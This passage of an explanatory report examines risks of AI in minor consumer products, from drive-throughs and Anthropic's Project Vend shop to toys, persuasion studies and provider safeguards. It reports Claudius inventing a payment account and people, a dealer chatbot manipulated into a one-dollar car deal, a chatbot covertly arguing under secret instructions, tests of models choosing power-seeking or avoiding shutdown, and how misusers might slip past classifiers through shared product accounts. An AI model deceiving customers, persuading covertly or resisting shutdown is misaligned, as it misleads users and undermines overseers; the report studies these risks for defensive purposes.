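Suppliers like to report how seldom employees have to step in, but a low rate can mislead. An earlier Intouch Insight study found that employees intervened in 22% of AI orders overall, 33% at Wendy's and 30% at Taco Bell, but only 3% at the chicken chain Bojangles, which uses Hi Auto. The Next Web's *Taco Bell’s voice AI expansion* presents this as a sign that Hi Auto's technology is more mature. But Intouch Insight also reported that the chain with the 3% rate scored 11 percentage points below the accuracy benchmark, so Bojangles' employees may have stayed out of orders that needed them. The employee on the headset gives a drive-through an unusually good safeguard, but only if that person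 is listening and willing to interrupt.

### A shop run by Claude

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gave a model control of a whole, very small business. This was more control than Vader, which could only talk, or a drive-through system, which takes food orders. The experiment, Project Vend, began in Anthropic's San Francisco office in the spring of 2025. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop consisting of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Sonnet 3.7 was one of the strongest models on sale at the time, so the shop fits the description "frontier-grade" better than Vader does.

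The model, called Claudius, chose what to stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on the office's messaging system. It could search the web, keep notes and write to suppliers. Andon Labs' staff did the physical work. In an account published that June, Anthropic said frankly that the first month had gone badly.

Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests and refused to help employees who asked for harmful items, but it ran the shop poorly. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost about $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It bought tungsten cubes, which an employee had requested as a joke, and sold them for less than they cost. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. One customer questioned the staff discount because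 nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced an end to discounts, but was offering them again within days. The business started with about $1,000 and was worth less than $800 a month later.

At the end of March, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and replied with annoyance when a real employee corrected it. It claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' home address. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When told that it was a language model and had no body, it tried to alert the building's security. It eventually described the episode as an April Fool's joke and went back to work. Anthropic couldn't fully explain what had happened. Nobody lost anything, but a customer of a real shop might have believed the promise and waited for the delivery.

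Anthropic described a second phase in December 2025. Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, ran the business, which had expanded to New York and London. Claudius now had records of its customers and of what each item had cost, and it had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic also added a second AI as chief executive to impose discipline. It reduced discounts but approved most requests for lenient treatment, perhaps because it was based on the same kind of model and had the same tendency to please. Basic improvements such as the cost records seem to have helped more than the chief executive did.

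Claudius still fell for odd proposals. It was ready to agree to buy onions in advance at a fixed price until somebody mentioned that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. The *Wall Street Journal* tried a version in its newsroom that month, and reporters persuaded it to give away nearly all of its stock, including a games console, which left it more than $1,000 in debt. The reporters were trying to break it. Ordinary customers would be less inventive, but free goods give them a reason to learn how to manipulate the machine.

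### The airline that blamed its chatbot

Anthropic could treat Claudius's losses as research costs. In a normal business, a chatbot's mistake can also cost customers money, and a 2024 Canadian case concerned who should pay.

Jake Moffatt visited Air Canada's website in November 2022 after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket immediately and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. This was false. A page the chatbot had linked to said the airline didn't give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied for the refund, but Air Canada refused.

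Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that it couldn't be held liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it a remarkable submission. He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of a website against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

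The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot was probably an older kind rather than a general-purpose model, since the conversation took place in the month ChatGPT came out. The reasoning would apply at least as well to a model rented from a provider, because it depends on whose website the answer appeared on. If a company blames its provider, that dispute is between the two of them and doesn't involve the customer.

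Some chatbot promises won't be binding. In December 2023, a visitor to a California car dealer's website told its ChatGPT-based assistant to agree with anything he said, then got it to accept one dollar for a new Chevrolet, but he didn't get the car. Unlike Moffatt, who spent money because he believed a plausible statement, the visitor had written the promise himself.

### Which failures last longest?

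These cases fall into four kinds, which differ in who pays and in how soon anyone notices.

| Kind of failure | Main example | Cost | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offence | Fortnite's Darth Vader | Players heard swearing and a slur | Within 30 minutes for the swearing, by Epic's account |
| Wrong orders | Drive-throughs | A customer waits, or pays for food she didn't want | An employee can correct the order at once; accuracy at AI restaurants rose over a year |
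| Lost money | Project Vend | The shop lost a few hundred dollars in its first month | Months, with new models and better records |
| False promises | Air Canada | A passenger was out of pocket by C$650.88 | About 15 months until the tribunal ordered payment |

None of these failures was grave. The largest individual loss was around $1,000, and the people who lost it had set up the machine to see what would happen. Vader's swearing was the most offensive failure, but it did the least financial damage and was fixed fastest, because anyone who heard it knew at once that something was wrong. The chatbot's answer to Moffatt was polite and believable, so he discovered the mistake only when he asked for his money. If the chatbot told other passengers the same thing, some of them probably gave up after the first refusal.

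This makes the public record a poor guide to how often each kind of failure happens. The Mountain Dew video had more than 21.5 million views, over ten times the number of orders Taco Bell said its system had processed. *Report 6654* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms from AI, lists the 18,000 cups of water as an incident based on the BBC's story. Nobody files a report when an order is filled correctly, so counting incidents exaggerates how badly these products usually behave.

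The record also misses failures too dull to share. The shopper who paid for fries with her chilli appears in it only because Intouch Insight had sent her with a questionnaire. Chipotle's assistant may have been able to write Python for weeks or months before a developer thought to ask. Paid shoppers partly solve this problem for restaurants, because they count good orders as well as bad ones. Nobody has published anything similar for game characters or for chatbots on shop websites.

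## How much do small exposures add up to?

One bad answer from a toy or kiosk usually does little harm, but small risks can add up when a rare fault affects many people, a mild influence reaches the same person many times, or many products share the same fault. A company can learn a lot about rare faults by testing more before launch, but those tests would not show whether a child becomes too attached to a toy over a year.

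### Three thousand clean answers

If a toymaker asks its talking bear 3,000 questions and every answer is acceptable, the bear may still give bad answers, because a rare fault can easily be absent from a sample. The toymaker can use the sample size to calculate how common the fault could be.

Let p be the chance that any one answer is bad. The chance that an answer is fine is then 1 − p, and if the answers are independent of each other, the chance that all n of them are fine is (1 − p)^n. By the usual convention, a value of p is ruled out if it would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest value that survives therefore solves:

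(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n tests with no failures, and statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. For the bear, the limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

Suppose 100,000 of these bears are in use and each has fifty exchanges a day with a child. That makes 5 million answers a day, and 0.1% of them is 5,000. The true number of bad answers could be zero, but the test can't rule out 5,000 a day. To show with the same confidence that there is fewer than one a day, the toymaker would have to lower the limit to one in 5 million, which takes 15 million clean tests.

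At the September 2026 price of GPT-6 Luna, generating 15 million short replies would cost about $3,000. A person who spent ten seconds reading each one would need about 20 working years. The toymaker could have another model read them, but if that model misjudged one answer in a thousand, it would make 15,000 mistakes. Someone would have to check the false alarms, and if the model missed real failures, the toymaker could wrongly conclude that there were none.

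One bad answer a day may not be the right target, either. Across 100,000 children, it means each child would hear one every 274 years on average. That is surely good enough if the bad answer is that matches are in the kitchen drawer, but 365 a year is far too many if one could get a child killed. At a failure rate of 0.1%, by contrast, each child would hear a bad answer about every 20 days.

Actual sales may be much larger than in this example. According to *L'impact de l'utilisation de jouets dotés d'IA sur le cerveau* (2026), a French science-news article, companies sold 22 million AI toys worldwide in 2025. If a tenth of those toys had fifty exchanges a day, a fault in one answer per million would occur 110 times a day.

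The rule of three also assumes that the test questions resemble the ones children ask. Testing the bear on three thousand questions about dinosaurs gives little evidence of how it would handle a question about knives.

### When one bad answer leads to another

A chatbot's earlier replies are part of the input for its next one, so its answers are not independent the way coin tosses are.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) gave 15 models the same tasks either in one complete message or spread over several. The models performed 39% worse on average when the task was spread out. They lost some ability, but mostly they became less reliable, and once they had made a mistake they didn't recover. The tasks tested competence rather than safety, but a toy that misunderstands a child early in a conversation may well keep misunderstanding her.

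*CompanionSafe* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It tested ten character-playing models in simulated conversations meant to draw out unsafe replies. Among the seven-turn conversations that produced an unsafe reply, only 16% did so at the first turn. In about 44%, the first unsafe reply came after the third turn, including 16% where it came at the sixth or seventh. A tester who asked one question and then started afresh would have missed most of these failures. Because the conversations were designed to provoke unsafe replies, they don't show how often such replies would occur in ordinary use.

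In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), models talked with simulated children, and their answers often got worse as the conversation went on, even when they did well on single questions. Telling the models the child's age improved their answers overall but didn't significantly slow the decline.

All this reduces the value of the toymaker's 3,000 clean answers. Suppose they came from 150 conversations of twenty exchanges each. If failures tend to come in runs, the toymaker may have little more than 150 independent tests, and by the rule of three, up to 2% of conversations could go wrong. With one such conversation per bear per day, that could be 2,000 children a day. If the toymaker instead asked each question in a new conversation, it learned almost nothing about how the bear responds in the twentieth exchange. It would do better to test whole conversations about as long as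 children's real ones and count each as a single test.

When failures come in runs, the same number of them can also affect fewer children, more often. Five thousand bad answers a day could mean one each for 5,000 children or twenty each for 250, and the second is probably worse.

A toymaker may be able to reduce the problem easily by sending the model only the child's side of the conversation, though the toy might then be unable to continue a story it had started. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) reviews research suggesting that models rely too heavily on their own earlier mistakes. In one study it cites, leaving out all of the model's previous replies sometimes did no harm to the conversation.

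OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates to help the chatbot notice when risk builds up over time. The announcement was about ChatGPT, so a toy that uses an OpenAI model through the API may not benefit.

### Forecasting the worst question

If 15 million tests are too many, a company can try to get more information from each one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this, developed mostly at Anthropic.

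An ordinary test records only whether the answer was good or bad. But a model's answers vary, so a question that got a good answer once might get a bad one on the next try. The researchers call the chance that a question gets a bad answer its elicitation probability. A question that gets a bad answer once in a thousand tries is much more worrying than one that gets a bad answer once in a billion, although both would probably get a good answer in a single test.

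The method measures this probability for every test question and tracks how quickly the highest values rise as the number of questions grows. The negative logarithm of the highest probability tends to follow a power law, shrinking by about the same factor each time the number of questions goes up tenfold.

Suppose, with made-up figures, that the worst question in 100 has a one in 100 million chance of a bad answer (10^−8), and the worst in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance (10^−4). If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in questions, the worst question in 10,000 will have a one in 100 chance, and the worst in 100,000 a one in ten chance. A company that tested 1,000 questions would almost certainly have seen only good answers, but it could use this trend to predict the one in ten failure rate.

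Jones and colleagues tested this with questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sizes, 72% were. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, which is the more dangerous error because it makes a product look safer than it is. Forecasts from a simpler statistical method were too low 72% of the time.

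They also tested a situation close to that of a provider supplying many product makers. They had a model write 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Then they used multiple-choice questions to measure how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was, under each prompt, to choose an undesirable action such as seeking power or avoiding being switched off. Forecasts for the worst prompt were off by an average of 5 percentage points. A provider with 100,000 customers could in principle test 1,000 of their prompts and estimate how badly its model would behave under the worst of the rest. However, answers to multiple-choice questions may not predict what a toy says to a child.

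For rented models, the main practical difficulty is measuring tiny probabilities. The researchers usually calculated them from the probabilities the model gave to each token of a specified harmful answer, but not every provider reveals these. The alternative is to estimate them by asking each question many times. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers collected at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 questions, and the forecasts remained fairly accurate. A million short replies would cost about $200 at GPT-6 Luna's price, so even a small toymaker could afford the repeated questioning.

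Jones and colleagues tested the method only on forecasts of up to a thousandfold increase in the number of questions. One day's use of the 100,000 bears involves about 1,700 times as many questions as the 3,000 tests, and a year's use involves about 600,000 times as many. The researchers think longer forecasts should work but haven't shown it. They also assumed that people would keep asking the same kinds of questions, which won't hold if a video teaches thousands of children a new way to make the bear swear.

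### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

A rare fault does its damage in a single answer, but a talking product might also influence its users through many remarks that would each look harmless to a reviewer. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. People noticed immediately, but a subtler effort might go unnoticed for months.

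*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion by a chatbot on 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants first had four weeks to get used to a chatbot platform the researchers had built. For the next eight weeks, some used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

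Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, with a margin of error that included zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, just large enough to detect, and the open conversation's effect was 0.36.

The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw the subject mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more chances for it to make its case. When the subject did come up, the chatbot typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

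More exposure did little to increase the effect on people's views. Participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings for persuasion had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their views moved no further. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was growing. It may have faded, since it was larger among people who had an opening for the subject in the day before the final survey (0.099 standard deviations) than among those who had one in the previous week (0.059). The researchers warn that this comparison isn't proof, because people's own behaviour determined which group they were in. But if the effect does fade, each small push may largely wear off before the next one arrives.

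Because of the attempt, users also found the chatbot slightly more biased than the ordinary version and were less willing to recommend it.

These results make it less likely that a kiosk or game character could quietly change its customers' politics, since politics would come up even less often there. But a 1-point shift, if real, would change 10,000 votes among a million users, and Velez and colleagues note that effects of this size could matter in a close election.

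### Would a toy have more influence?

The results are less reassuring about toys, because the participants were adults who knew they were in a study and already had political opinions. A four-year-old has fewer settled opinions and may find it harder to recognise that a toy is trying to persuade her. She also wouldn't switch to a rival chatbot if the toy seemed biased.

The biggest difference may be how often the subject comes up. A toy bear could not easily bring up basic income in a chat about dinosaurs, but if its maker wanted children to keep playing or to ask for another toy, almost any conversation would provide an opening. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that was either favourable or balanced. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the covert effect, and a difference of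 0.101 remained three weeks later.

A toy can be affectionate in every reply, so emotional attachment doesn't depend on a suitable moment in the conversation. It also doesn't have to overcome an existing opinion. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how attachment builds up. In this trial, about 2,000 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship, and randomly assigned people to them.

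At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people's sadness when conversations ended rose over the month, and it rose faster with the warm versions. Much of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose their chatbot. People who had talked to a warm version were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had just one conversation, and warmth had no detectable effect on their inclination to seek AI companionship a month later.

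Attachment built up with repetition, unlike the covert political effect. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they associate with dependency, though it is not a diagnosis. They estimate that a warm version produced one more case than a cold one for every 23 people. At that rate, a product with 100,000 users would produce about 4,300 additional cases. A month of using the warm version didn't measurably improve or harm people's emotional or social health.

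The moderately warm version had the strongest effects, while the warmest put some people off. Typical models released in 2025 were already fairly close to the moderate version. A toymaker's instructions to be a kind, lively companion would probably make a model warmer, but nobody knows how much warmth would be too much for a five-year-old.

Memory of earlier chats made little difference to attachment in this trial. But *Tailored to you* (2026), a five-day study of 992 people, found that personalised models changed how participants sought advice and shared information, so memory may affect users in other ways.

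Longer studies exist, but they are worse at establishing causes. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept up intensive use tended to report lower well-being and less in-person time with others. The associations were small. The researchers also measured later chatbot use and time with others in the same survey, so talking to AI characters may have replaced human company, or people with less company may have turned to the characters.

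*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a randomised trial by OpenAI and MIT, has a similar weakness. Participants who used a chatbot for longer each day were slightly lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but they chose how long to talk. The trial did randomly assign people to text or to different voices, and its week-by-week analysis found no clear effect of an engaging voice. That is mildly reassuring about talking products, at least for adults.

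The evidence on children covers hours rather than months. UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) describes eight children who tried AI toys at the University of Washington. They started with curious introductory questions, then moved on to the frustration and antipathy in the title. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* acknowledges that short sessions with adults present can't show how play changes once a toy is familiar. A child may get bored with it, as children do with most toys. But the adults in the British trial became more attached to their warm chatbots even as they found them less engaging.

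### Ten toys and one model

A farmer who plants a single variety of wheat can lose the whole crop to one disease. When many companies similarly rely on the same algorithm, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture.

Suppose ten products each have a 1% chance of a serious fault in any given week. If the faults are independent, the chance that exactly five products fail in the same week is 252 × 0.01^5 × 0.99^5, where 252 is the number of ways to pick five products out of ten. Adding the much smaller chances of six or more failures gives about one in 40 million, or about once in 800,000 years. If all the faults share a single cause, all ten products fail together in 1% of weeks, or about once every two years.

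The average number of failures is the same in both cases. With independent faults, at least one product fails in nearly 10% of weeks, while with a shared cause, failures occur in only 1% of weeks. Sharing a model therefore makes bad weeks rarer but much worse. This hardly matters if a toy merely stops talking, but it matters more if the toy gives dangerous advice, because a parent who switches brands gets the same advice from the new toy.

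Even a small shared risk can account for most of the chance that many products fail at once. If only a hundredth of each product's 1% risk came from a shared cause, all ten products would fail together about once in 190 years. That is roughly 4,000 times as often as five or more would fail together if the faults were independent.

Real products fall in between. A provider that replaces an old model can change every toy that uses it, and the flawed website plug-ins left about 8,000 sites with the same weakness. But two toys with the same model may not share every fault, because each toymaker adds its own instructions and filters.

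Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) shows that a monoculture can be harmful even if nothing breaks. They imagine two firms hiring from the same pool of applicants. Each can use its own imperfect judgement or a shared algorithm that is somewhat more accurate. Each firm may do better with the algorithm, whatever the other does. But when both use it, the second firm takes the next name on the same list, even where a separate judgement might have caught a mistake. In some cases, the two firms together would hire better people without the algorithm.

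As in hiring, a second opinion is worth less when it comes from the same model as the first. A child who doubts what her talking bear said about a berry learns little by asking a talking rabbit that uses the same model.

The losses may be modest even in hiring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the losses in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in that market. It leaves open how large the losses could be in other models of monoculture.

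Researchers can measure how much products' failures overlap. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) compares how often several systems all fail the same person with how often that would happen if their failures were independent. For example, if two chatbots each fail 10% of users independently, both will fail 1% of users. If both actually fail 5%, shared failures are five times as common as they would be by chance. In the paper's experiments, systems that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often, but the results for systems built on the same general model were mixed.

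A consumer group could do the same with toys by asking ten of them the same questions and counting how often they failed on the same ones. The group wouldn't need to know which models the toys used, though an unusually large overlap would be a good reason to ask.

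## Can a trivial product open a way to serious harm?

Most of the harm from toys and kiosks so far has been accidental. A more serious worry is that someone will deliberately choose a trivial product because the model inside it can help make a poison or carry out a cyberattack and nobody seems to be monitoring it.

### A question for the wizard

Suppose a small studio sells a game in which players talk to a wizard that runs on a rented general-purpose model. A man who wants to make a poison knows that OpenAI monitors ChatGPT and may close his account, so he buys the game and asks the wizard. Neither of the studio's two employees reads the players' conversations.

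For this to lead to serious harm, the model has to have dangerous knowledge, and both the studio's instructions and the model's own refusals have to fail. The man's questions have to go unnoticed long enough for him to get useful answers. For the game to make a difference, the wizard also has to give him something he couldn't have got as easily elsewhere.

In the summer of 2025, hundreds of people around the world asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation summarised in *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). Most asked about poisons. Experts who later reviewed the exchanges reportedly judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users. The case is evidence that people want such help, but because these users went to the monitored chatbot, it is not evidence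 that anyone has sought that help through a minor consumer product.

The wizard's model may lack the knowledge to be dangerous. Minor products mostly use light models, and price will probably keep them doing so for a while. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 at $10 per million tokens sent and $50 per million returned, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A talking bear that used it for fifty short exchanges a day would cost its maker about $365 a year, a hundred times as much as with GPT-6 Luna. However, Epoch AI roughly estimates that the price of a given level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. If that continues, a hundredfold difference will disappear in two to three years, and toys could then contain models about as capable as the ones providers guard most carefully today. That estimate is based on general tests, and a small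 model that matches a large one on those may still have less knowledge of specialised chemistry.

A studio with more money can use a frontier model now. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

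### Protections that come with the model

To protect its models, Anthropic trains them to refuse dangerous requests, runs classifiers alongside them, controls who gets access and examines usage afterwards. The training is part of the model and is therefore present in every product that uses it. The classifiers run on the provider's side, so they can check a request from a game just as they check one from the provider's own chatbot.

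Claude Fable 5 launched with classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When they flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the classifiers also caught many harmless questions. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that had cut the biology hand-offs by about 85% in testing. A product maker that rents the model doesn't have to build or update these safeguards.

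It also can't avoid these checks by renting the model through another company. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models with the strictest rules, including Fable 5.2, and applies those rules on every platform that offers the models. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still apply to customers who are allowed to keep their data out of its storage. If the wizard runs on Fable 5.2, the man with the poison question should face the same classifiers as he would in Anthropic's own app.

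OpenAI also sorts requests by risk and says it may restrict or block users over suspicious biological or chemical activity. It introduced these checks with GPT-5, and it is unclear whether they cover its cheapest models, the ones a toymaker is most likely to use.

These classifiers are meant to block help with weapons and hacking, so they would not stop a toy bear from explaining how to light a match. Providers have worked much harder to prevent the gravest misuse than to prevent the everyday failures that testers keep finding in toys, which they leave largely to the toymaker. That priority is sensible, and it means that a bear's mistakes about matches are weak evidence that it would help with a nerve agent.

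The classifiers have held up fairly well in tests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that people spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break a system of this kind and none found a universal jailbreak, a technique that would consistently get highly detailed answers to all the target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system also needed less than a fortieth of the computation of one of the team's earlier classifiers. This matters for minor products because a provider that sells answers for hundredths of a cent is unlikely to run a check that costs more than the answer.

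Fable 5's launch tests were slightly less reassuring. More than 1,000 hours of outside testing produced no universal jailbreak against its cybersecurity safeguards, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief early test. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. Anthropic says it wants to make any remaining Fable jailbreak so slow and costly to develop that it can catch the person responsible before they use it at scale. To do that, Anthropic has to notice when the same person keeps trying.

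### One customer, ten thousand players

This is easier to notice on ChatGPT, where a signed-in user's conversations belong to one account. When the same person talks to the wizard, the provider receives his questions through the studio's account, mixed with those of other players. If 10,000 players each send 20 messages a day, the studio sends 200,000 requests a day. Thirty alarming requests from one man would be 0.015% of that traffic, but they might be most of what he sent that day from his own ChatGPT account.

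A classifier can still judge each request separately, but it will miss some misuse. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that harmful intentions often become clear only when several interactions are viewed together, and that bad actors may coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives the same reason for keeping data from the most capable Claude models for 30 days. That rule doesn't cover Anthropic's other models, so a toymaker that uses a cheaper Claude model may leave less of a record to search.

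OpenAI addresses the problem of shared accounts with the safety identifier, a code that a product maker attaches to each request to show which user it came from. OpenAI suggests making the code by hashing an email address or user name. Hashing always turns the same input into the same string of characters, so OpenAI can recognise a returning player without learning who they are.

Without identifiers, OpenAI can act only against the studio. If the studio's requests repeatedly reach a high level of risk, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If these requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the whole studio's access to the model. With identifiers, it can block one player and leave the game running. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a similar arrangement for suspicious hacking requests, in which OpenAI may suspend a single user after human review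 and warnings.

This gives the studio its own reason to send identifiers, since one player could otherwise get the whole game switched off. But OpenAI only recommends identifiers, and Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* also makes them optional for the product maker. A small company may never have heard of them. Some of the website owners in Kaya and colleagues' study hadn't noticed that their chatbots had stopped working, so they may well have missed a warning email too. If a company sent no identifiers and missed the warning, OpenAI would eventually cut it off. That would stop the misuse, but it would also stop all legitimate use of the model through that company's product, and OpenAI wouldn't know who was responsible.

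Identifiers also work better for some products than for others. A game usually has player accounts, but a talking bear may have one account for a whole family, and a burger kiosk has none. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* suggests sending a session code for people who haven't logged in. Blocking that code won't keep anyone away for long, because it identifies only a single visit. Even in a game, OpenAI relies on the studio to stop a blocked player from opening a new account.

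The code usually identifies a player only within one product. Two studios that number their players differently will send unrelated codes for the same man, and neither will match his ChatGPT account. If OpenAI has banned him from ChatGPT, it may not recognize him when he talks to the wizard.

A reseller between the studio and the provider does not necessarily make this worse. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a service that passes the codes on to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta if the product maker has set them.

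The newest monitoring systems are designed for larger customers. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, developed with big banks and others, lets a company keep its data while Anthropic's software looks for patterns across many conversations. The warnings go to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to review them. This arrangement suits a bank with a security department much better than a studio with two employees.

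### If the model is open-weight

An open-weight model comes with its trained refusals but without the provider's classifiers, bans or monitoring, though the studio could add its own classifier and keep its own records. The refusals are also less secure because, as Pearl points out, people already know how to modify a downloaded model so that it no longer refuses.

The table compares the protections a misuser would meet in each place.

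| Protection | Provider's own chatbot | Product with a rented model | Product with an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless someone has removed them |
| Provider's classifiers | Yes | Yes, for the models the provider covers | No |
| Bans on individuals | By account | By the provider only if the product maker sends identifiers | Only by the product maker |
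| Detection across conversations | By account | Across the whole product, or by user with identifiers | Only by the product maker |

### Why not just open an account?

The strongest reason to doubt the wizard story is that the man could rent a similar model directly, probably with little more than an email address and a credit card, and wouldn't have to work around a studio's instructions to stay in character. If he is worried about monitoring, he could run an open-weight model on his own computer, given a powerful enough machine and some technical skill. He would also get longer answers. A talking bear with FoloToy's default settings would be very poor for learning chemistry, because it keeps replies short and stores no conversation.

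This is an argument about marginal risk. Anthropic applies the same idea to its own models when it asks whether they could give a malicious person help not available elsewhere, such as from a search engine. Its draft scale for rating jailbreaks uses the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The scale would rate a jailbreak as severe if it got a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could. A jailbreak that does the same today scores zero, because attackers can already find the flaw with any security scanner.

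By this reasoning, a wizard that repeats what a cheap developer account would have provided adds almost nothing, even if the transcript looks alarming. Members of the armed group Boko Haram reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping and then used the motorcycles in an attack. Pearl similarly argues that a decent book on off-road riding would probably have helped them as much.

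The argument is convincing for ordinary people asking about ordinary models, which covers nearly everyone who talks to a toy or a kiosk. It is weaker when the person can't get the model any other way or wants to hide who they are.

### Models that few people may use

Providers now reserve some abilities for people they have vetted. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offers it only to approved partners. OpenAI reviews applicants for its specialist cybersecurity models. When it announced the upcoming release of Astra, OpenAI planned to give a group of testers the most advanced cybersecurity abilities first.

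If a security company with this kind of access put a chat window on its website, any visitor could talk to a model that the provider had meant to keep from them. The same thing happened with AI Dungeon and GPT-3, but the consequences here could be far worse.

Anthropic has anticipated this in its *Cyber Verification Program*, which loosens the safeguards for security professionals in three tiers. Individual applicants need government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic reviews applications for the highest tier with the US government. Approval covers only work on the organisation's own systems. A company that wants to build a product on this access has to apply again, and can succeed only if its customers can neither direct the model nor see its raw output. Under Anthropic's rules, approval is "not yet available" for products whose customers can prompt the model.

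A game character or talking bear is that sort of product, so under these rules it can't have the loosened version. Each OpenAI approval also covers only a particular person or service, project, model and product. For now the marginal-risk argument holds, because a minor product can offer only the version of the model that the public can already use. It would fail if providers began to approve open-ended products, or if a vetted company ignored its terms and its provider didn't notice.

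A thief could also steal a toymaker's API key, use the model without the toy's instructions and leave the toymaker with the bill. Anthropic has seen misuse that involved credentials stolen from its business customers, and such cases are hard to detect without monitoring. The key wouldn't unlock a restricted model, because the toymaker never had access to one, but it would let the thief act under the toymaker's name. Anthropic's programme for vetted users requires even the lowest tier to replace their keys at least every seven days. That rule doesn't apply to an ordinary toymaker, who may keep the same key for years.

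### After a ban

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. The total includes every kind of violation, even use from an unsupported country, so it is a poor measure of how many of these users were dangerous.

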